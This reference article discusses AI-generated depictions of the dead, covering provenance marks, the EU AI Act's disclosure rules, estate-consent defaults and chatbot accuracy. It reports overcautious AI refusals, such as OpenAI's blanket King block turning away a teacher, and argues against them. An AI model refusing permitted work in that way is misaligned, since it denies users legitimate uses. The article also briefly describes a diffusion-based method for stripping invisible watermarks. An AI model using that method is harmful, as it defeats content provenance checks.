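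*C2PA* is a standard for attaching a signed history to a file, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops it. The software that creates or edits a picture adds a record of the tool, the time and the changes, along with a digital fingerprint of the content, and signs it all with a cryptographic key. If someone alters the picture without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches. The record can list every edit separately, which makes it suitable for altered historical photographs. But a screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many websites discard the record when they compress an upload, so its absence is weak evidence of whether a picture is authentic.

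*SynthID*, from Google DeepMind, hides a pattern in a picture's pixels. One neural network makes changes too small for people to see, and another learns to detect them. Because the signal is in the pixels, it survives a screenshot and usually survives cropping and compression. Heavy editing can destroy it, and so can a method that Xuandong Zhao and colleagues demonstrated on several invisible watermarks in 2023. The method adds random noise to a picture and then has a diffusion model remove the noise, which produces nearly the same picture without the mark. The mark is also less useful to a historian than a C2PA record, because it shows that a model processed the picture but not what the model changed. A library that used Gemini to repair a scratch would get a mark much like the one on an invented scene.

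OpenAI now marks its images with both C2PA and SynthID, so that one may remain if the other is lost. It used its own invisible watermark on version 2.0. xAI's policy and OpenAI's terms for synthetic voices forbid users from removing the marks. People who run an open model on their own computer can switch the marking off.

Neither technique can prove that a historical record is authentic. If a museum signs a scan of Pruitt's photograph today, the signature doesn't prove that the print was genuine or that it dates from 1934.

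### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. An amendment gave companies whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Companies that breach the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The article requires companies that offer chatbots, including a simulated Lincoln, to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Companies that offer generators must mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Standard editing that doesn't substantially alter the material is exempt, so repairing a scratch on Pruitt's photograph probably needs no mark, but animating it does. Organisations and people who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes to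 their audience. For obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works, they may do this in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Someone who posts the Holt clip as a hobby doesn't have to disclose it, but a page owner who earns money from such posts probably does.

The Act's definition of a deepfake probably covers dead people such as Pruitt, who died in 1968, though the EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on the question. The Act defines a deepfake as realistic AI content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. A lawyer could argue that "existing" excludes the dead, but that reading is hard to defend because the word also applies to events, which are usually over by the time anyone fakes them. If it meant "existing now", the definition would leave out a fake of yesterday's riot. It more likely means "real as opposed to fictional".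 The German text, which has the same legal force as the English, uses *wirklich*, meaning "real".

On that reading, the definition also covers altered pictures of real past events, such as the crowd that researchers added to the Tiananmen Square photograph. Complete inventions are harder to classify. The Pruitt newsreel qualifies because he was a real person, even though the speech never happened. Hannelore Kaufmann, the girl on the tricycle whom Facebook posts presented as a victim of Auschwitz, never existed. A regulator could argue that the posts still depict a victim of a real event, but a portrait of a child on a tricycle doesn't resemble an event. The duty to disclose deepfakes may therefore not apply to her picture, but the duty to mark synthetic images does, because it covers all of them.

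## What should an AI system do by default?

Few AI companies' policies mention the dead, and in much of the United States the law permits AI-generated clips of dead people that are distributed free. Whether a system will make one therefore depends mostly on the developer's default. A developer can follow the law and add nothing, honour objections from estates, require their permission, protect everyone for a fixed number of years after death, or have the system judge each request separately.

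### Five defaults and their defenders

The argument for letting AI systems make whatever the law allows is that legislators and judges answer to the public, while a company's policy staff don't. Joanne Jang of OpenAI made part of this argument when she wrote in Reservoir Samples that lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. She added that companies tend to overlook the downside of caution, because nobody sees the ideas that a refusal prevented.

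Jang nevertheless supported an opt-out for public figures, and OpenAI later offered one to estates. An opt-out lets historians and satirists work without asking permission, but people can object only once they know about the problem. In July 2026 Meta applied an opt-out to living people. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), its image generator let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. Meta didn't notify the people depicted, who had to opt out themselves. The campaign group Public Citizen called this an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The dead can't change such a setting, so they depend on an heir who knows that it exists.

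An opt-in default requires whoever wants to use a likeness to get permission first, and ElevenLabs takes this approach with its dead performers. Andrew Young, a former adviser to Martin Luther King Jr., defended this kind of family control in 2001. WAMC's *King's Family Builds Its Own Legacy Of Legal Battles* (2015) quotes him complaining that the country had given King a holiday but denied his family control of "his words, his images, his ideas".

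*A Right to Be Left Dead* (Bartholomew, 2024) defends a fixed term of about one generation during which heirs could control digital performances by the dead. Bartholomew thinks this would prevent a rush to exploit stars as soon as they die. He thinks it would also give heirs a reason to collect recordings from old phones and computers before they decay, and let studios finish interrupted work, as they did after Paul Walker died during the making of *Furious 7*. He would give the right only to people who had made money from their persona while alive. The Georgia judges took the opposite view in 1982, when they protected King's image even though he had never sold it.

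Finally, a system can judge each request by asking five questions:

1. How realistic will the result be?
2. Does it invent words or acts?
3. What is it for?
4. Who could it hurt?
5. Could it pass as a record if someone copied it without its label?

Jang described OpenAI as moving in this direction, away from blanket refusals. Arbel and Lopez (2025), in *Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave*, propose a default that varies with the purpose. They want probate courts, which handle estates, to presume that relatives may use a dead person's online material for memorials and teaching, and that other uses need the person's explicit consent. Applied literally to historical figures, this would be too strict. It would rule out satire of Hitler, for example, because he never consented to it. But varying the default by purpose is a good idea.

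### Eight requests

The table applies each default to the same eight requests. In every request, the user is an American who won't make money from the result. In the table, the opt-out and opt-in cover any recognisable depiction, as OpenAI's block on King did. The fixed term, during which the estate must agree, is 50 years, as in the Danish draft. Using Bartholomew's single generation instead would give the same answers.

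| Request | Whatever the law allows | Estate opt-out | Estate opt-in | Fixed term | Judgment by request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King shoplifting, on video | Yes | No, because his estate has objected | No, unless his estate agrees | Yes, since 2019 | No |
| King's documented words in his voice, for a class | Probably | No, for the same reason | Only with a licence | Yes, though copyright still covers the words | Yes, with a spoken notice and the source |
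| A photorealistic Auschwitz prisoner, invented | Yes | Yes, because no real person is shown | Yes, because no real person is shown | Yes, because no real person is shown | No, but a drawing is fine |
| A cartoon satire of Hitler | Yes | Yes, unless a relative objects | No, unless a relative agrees | Yes | Yes |
| Colouring a family's 1910 photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the user can prove they are the heir | Yes | Yes, with a note that the colours are guesses |
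| A debate with Churchill, in text | Yes | Yes, unless his estate objects | No, unless his estate agrees | Yes | Yes, with his documented views marked |
| A farewell message from a singer who died last week | Depends on her home state | Yes, until her estate objects | No, unless her estate agrees | No, unless her estate agrees | Only in words she left for the purpose |
| A portrait of a Roman emperor | Yes | Yes | No, because nobody can agree | Yes | Yes, with a note on what is guesswork |

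Four of the five defaults have trouble with a request to depict an invented prisoner, because likeness laws, estates and fixed terms after death all depend on there being a real person. Yet Facebook posts that presented an invented girl on a tricycle as an Auschwitz victim misled readers as badly as a fake picture of a real victim would have. The system can recognize this danger only by asking whether the picture could pass as a historical record.

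The two King requests show that an estate's objection can block acceptable uses along with harmful ones. OpenAI stopped all depictions of King, so it refused both a teacher who wanted to hear one of his letters read aloud and someone who wanted a clip of him shoplifting. The fixed term is too permissive because it would have allowed both requests since 2019, even though two of King's children are still alive and the shoplifting clip uses a racial stereotype that is still in circulation.

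An opt-in rule gives absurd results for the emperor and for Hitler. A company could limit the rule to realistic depictions, which would allow the cartoon and the Churchill debate. It could also waive the rule for people with no living heirs, which would allow depictions of the emperor but also of many victims of genocide.

A fixed term works best for the singer. Relatives arranging a funeral can't be expected to search the internet for fakes, and they may not yet have an executor who can write to a company. Two days after Dolly Parton died, Mashable found YouTube videos with fabricated thumbnails of her in a hospital gown with tubes taped to her face, according to SmarterArticles' *Dolly Parton and the Tribute Flood* (2026). Three of the four videos Mashable examined carried YouTube's AI label. The label may have stopped some viewers from believing the pictures, but it can't have made them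 much easier for her family to look at. People who mean well can also cause hurt. Spitale and Germani recount that fans made an AI avatar of the Chinese singer Qiao Renliang more than seven years after his death, and that his parents said it "exposed scars".

Someone judging each request separately would refuse the shoplifting video because it resembles store camera footage and invents a crime. A cartoon of Hitler couldn't pass for footage of him. A photorealistic portrait of a Roman emperor won't be mistaken for a photograph, because people know ancient Rome had no cameras, but it can still mislead them about his looks. In 2020 the designer Daniel Voshart made photorealistic portraits of 54 emperors from their busts. Marble busts have mostly lost their paint, so he had to infer the emperors' skin and hair colour from ancient descriptions or guess.

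The table favors the last column, because weighing each case was bound to produce answers that look sensible. It doesn't show whether a system could reach those answers reliably. Two people who word the same request slightly differently may get different answers, whereas a rule based on the date of death would treat them the same. Users can also lie about their purpose. The system should therefore rely mainly on what it can see, such as whether the result will look like a recording and whether it invents anything. A teacher's explanation might reasonably settle a doubtful case, but it shouldn't be enough to allow the shoplifting video, which would be just as convincing to strangers whatever the reason for making it.

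### Estates as censors

Ava DuVernay's film *Selma* (2014), about the 1965 voting rights marches in Alabama, includes several of Martin Luther King's speeches, all paraphrased. His estate had already licensed the film rights in his speeches to DreamWorks and Warner Bros. for a film that Steven Spielberg was due to produce, according to History News Network's *How the Martin Luther King estate controls the national hero’s image*. DuVernay therefore wrote new ones. Jacobson (2015), in *‘Selma’ director Ava DuVernay on writing new speeches for MLK*, says that she didn't have permission to use the originals. Project DISCO's *Paraphrasing Selma* quotes her as saying that she never asked, because the rights had gone to Spielberg, and that "with those rights came a certain collaboration". The film ends with a version of the speech in which King said that the arc of the moral universe bends toward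 justice, but omits that line.

So cinema audiences heard King speak invented lines because other people held the rights to his actual words. DuVernay didn't need the estate's permission to cast an actor as King, but if she had been using a video model that required the estate to opt in, she couldn't have shown him at all.

One defender of the estate is Shirley Franklin, who was mayor of Atlanta in 2006, when the city closed a multimillion-dollar deal with the family to keep King's papers. She pointed out, WAMC reports, that King had copyrighted his own work and wasn't wealthy. OUPblog argues that DuVernay could probably have quoted extracts without a licence under fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying. That may well be right, but a film-maker who relies on fair use risks a lawsuit, and King's family had already sued *USA Today* for printing "I Have a Dream". If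 a video model blocks King, its users can't choose to take that risk.

Heirs can also approve things that the dead person would probably have disliked. In 2018 King's estate let Ram, a maker of pickup trucks, use one of his sermons in a Super Bowl advertisement. The sermon warns against giving in to advertising (Fortune, 2018). King's daughter Bernice and the King Center distanced themselves from the decision, according to another Fortune (2018) article, so the estate's approval didn't reflect the views of the whole family.

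Greta Garbo, a more recent example, made no films after 1941 and spent most of her remaining years avoiding interviewers and photographers. SmarterArticles' *Greta Garbo Asked to Be Let Alone* (2026) describes an AI-generated advertisement, released that September, in which she promotes a Swedish bearing manufacturer and signs off with "I want to be alone". Her family approved it, and her great-nephew, one of three relatives who manage her legacy, said he wouldn't rule out a film role. Yet the national survey in *Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave* found overwhelming opposition to commercial and political uses of the dead, even by relatives. An opt-in rule lets an estate sell the uses the public likes least and refuse the educational uses the public supports.

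A company should still listen to estates, because relatives often know what would misrepresent the person, and they will have to see the clip. But it can review a clip when an estate complains without promising to remove it. Shi and DiFranzo suggest something similar for everyone a replica affects.

### People without estates

Most dead people have nobody who will ask OpenAI to block videos of them. After the company blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Henry Ajder, an expert on generative AI, said that many of the dead don't have "well-known and well-resourced estates" and that he wanted to avoid a "free-for-all" over everyone who isn't very famous, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI stops itself from generating 'disrespectful' Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes*. In RNZ (2025), Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, complains that OpenAI had mostly stopped the King videos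 but left many other celebrities unprotected.

Victims of mass murder are the least likely to have an estate, because the killers often murdered their relatives too. The perpetrators sometimes do have one. The historian Peter Longerich quoted the diaries of Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, in a biography published in 2010. Cordula Schacht, a lawyer who represented the Goebbels estate and whose father had been Hitler's economics minister, demanded royalties. She refused the publisher's offer to pay if the money went to a Holocaust charity, according to Taipei Times (2015). In DW's *Should the heirs of a war criminal get royalties?*, the publisher's lawyer rejected the idea of paying the heirs. A Munich court ruled in Schacht's favour in July 2015, and Times Higher Education reported that the publisher was appealing.

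The Goebbels case was about copyright and payment. The estate wasn't trying to stop the book, and its rights were about to expire, 70 years after his death. But if AI companies had required estates to opt in at the time, the holder of Goebbels's rights could have refused a historian's documentary about him, while nobody could have refused a false one about the people he helped to murder.

Memorials could object on behalf of people who have no estate, as the Auschwitz museum already does publicly. That would help, but official guardians can also obstruct historical work. Chinese prosecutors can sue over insults to "heroes and martyrs", and Bavaria used its copyright in *Mein Kampf* to block German reprints until the copyright expired at the end of 2015. A scholarly annotated edition came out days later. It seems better to let anyone object and ask them to show what is false or degrading, so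 that the outcome depends on the evidence rather than on who objects.

Jed Brubaker, who studies what happens to people's data after death, told Worth that Holocaust museums are asking whether they can build AI versions of the last survivors. While they are alive, survivors can agree to recorded answers and rule out AI-generated ones, a decision nobody could safely make for them later.

### The cost of refusing

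Teachers and satirists lose the most when a system refuses too much. Jang gives the example of the swastika. She accepts that it has a painful history, but argues that banning it completely would also block educational and cultural uses, so OpenAI tried to identify the harmful uses instead. Similarly, refusing to draw a rude cartoon of Hitler today protects nobody. Charlie Chaplin mocked him in *The Great Dictator* in 1940, while Germany was winning the war.

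Realistic satire is a harder case because some jokes depend on a convincing likeness. A user might say that the video of King shoplifting mocks the stereotype instead of spreading it. The system could offer the same idea as an obvious cartoon, which would lose some of its force, but satirical drawings have often been very effective.

A teacher who is refused can rephrase the request, try another tool or show the class a genuine photograph, but nobody can retrieve a fake clip once strangers have copied it. That difference justifies caution with anything that could pass as a record, but not refusing a cartoon that nobody would mistake for one.

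### One rule for millions of people

A mistake in a popular AI system's defaults can affect anyone who uses it. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew people of several races when users asked for German soldiers from 1943. Google had adjusted Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where that made no sense. The company then stopped Gemini from drawing people while it worked on the problem.

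Political pressure could lead to something worse, such as the future Graves imagines, in which half of all image generators make fun only of Democrats and the other half won't show real people. Case-by-case judgment is more vulnerable to such pressure than a statute or a cutoff date, because outsiders can't easily tell a biased judgment from an honest mistake.

Following only the law would still set a single default for everyone. OpenAI also set a single default when it allowed historical figures on Sora, and the King videos were the result. Companies can reduce the risk by publishing the rule, explaining refusals, and letting researchers test whether the system treats dead presidents of both parties alike. Users can also switch to another company's system or run an open model, though many won't.

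### Defaults for text

An encyclopedia doesn't need a family's permission to describe Churchill, so an estate's rights, and how long they last after death, have little bearing on a chatbot's answers about him. Accuracy matters far more, including when a student asks the chatbot to play Churchill in a debate about India.

The chatbot should mark what is documented. Churchill opposed self-government for India in public speeches in the 1930s. In 1942 Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, wrote in his diary that Churchill had told him he hated Indians. The chatbot should make clear to a student that the speeches are Churchill's own statements, while the remark depends on Amery's account. If the student then asks about Brexit, the chatbot shouldn't say how Churchill would have voted, but it can point out that he called for "a kind of United States of Europe" in 1946 and that both sides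 in the 2016 referendum claimed him as a supporter.

An AI system should also never invent quotations. A chatbot playing Churchill in a debate with a student has to make up nearly everything he says, so it should tell the student at the start that it is imitating him, and keep quotation marks, dates and sources for words he is known to have said or written. If the student asks "Did he really say that?", the chatbot should drop the character and answer. Models are much better at copying a passage from a supplied source than at remembering who said what, so a chatbot without the source should paraphrase and say that it can't confirm the wording. Many websites credit Churchill with "Success is not final, failure is not fatal", but nobody has found it in his speeches or writings.

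When people who have studied the evidence disagree, the chatbot should explain what each side relies on, not just report that the matter is controversial. The Bengal famine of 1943, which killed around three million people, is one example. Madhusree Mukerjee's *Churchill's Secret War* (2010) holds Churchill's government heavily responsible for refusing to send enough grain. Other historians put more weight on wartime inflation, the loss of rice from Burma after Japan conquered it, the shortage of ships and the failures of the provincial government. The chatbot should not present the existence of the gas chambers as a disputed question just because Holocaust deniers reject it.

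Finally, chatbots should discuss the dead frankly. Bartholomew points out that, because American families can't sue over defamation of the dead, the public can revise its opinion of presidents and pop stars as new evidence appears. A chatbot that softens the facts out of respect makes the same mistake as the models that toned down atrocities in Ortu and colleagues' test. Chatbots should be just as frank about someone who died last week. The singer's family can reasonably ask to be spared a fake farewell, but not to have her fraud conviction, if she had one, left out of her obituary. Because the dead can't reply, a chatbot should also say who made an accusation and what evidence supports it.

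These defaults make answers longer and role-play clumsier. A chatbot that added a caveat to every sentence would be useless for a debate, so it could give one notice at the start, list its sources at the end, and step out of character only when a factual claim goes beyond the evidence.

### The default that best survives

The following default is this reference's own inference from the table and the objections. It is judgment by request, with three fixed rules to make the judgments more predictable:

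1. The system doesn't make a realistic picture, video or voice clip that invents a real dead person's words or acts, or that invents a scene from a real atrocity, if the result could pass as a record once someone removed its label.
2. For ten years after a death, it makes a realistic replica only if the person agreed to it or, failing that, the closest relatives do. Their agreement doesn't override the first rule.
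3. Anyone may object to a result, including estates, memorials and historians, and an objection leads to a review. Nobody can veto documented words, accurate criticism, teaching or obvious satire.

The first rule stops the shoplifting video and the photorealistic prisoner. It doesn't require the system to recognise anyone, so it also protects someone as obscure as Samuel Pruitt, the invented labour leader. The class can still hear King's documented words if the clip opens with a spoken notice that the voice is synthetic. Someone could cut out the notice and mislead people about how King sounded, but the words would still be his. The ten-year period in the second rule matches the one in the German law on pictures and the first term in the NO FAKES Act. Any number would be somewhat arbitrary, and Qiao Renliang's parents might want a longer one.

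This default is hardest to defend when it blocks images of invented prisoners. Steven Spielberg filmed invented prisoners at Auschwitz for *Schindler's List* (1993) with actors and a replica of the camp, and few people think he falsified history. The German film students who used AI to depict a laundry at Auschwitz were doing much the same thing with less money, but a system following this default would refuse them. A company could make exceptions for film schools and museums that identify themselves and take responsibility for the result, as OpenAI and Google already do for some approved customers. A student working alone would still be refused, because the system can't distinguish that student from a spammer when both may type the same sentence. The default puts stopping the spammer first, and someone who thinks the student's film does more good than the spam does harm would reasonably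 choose differently.
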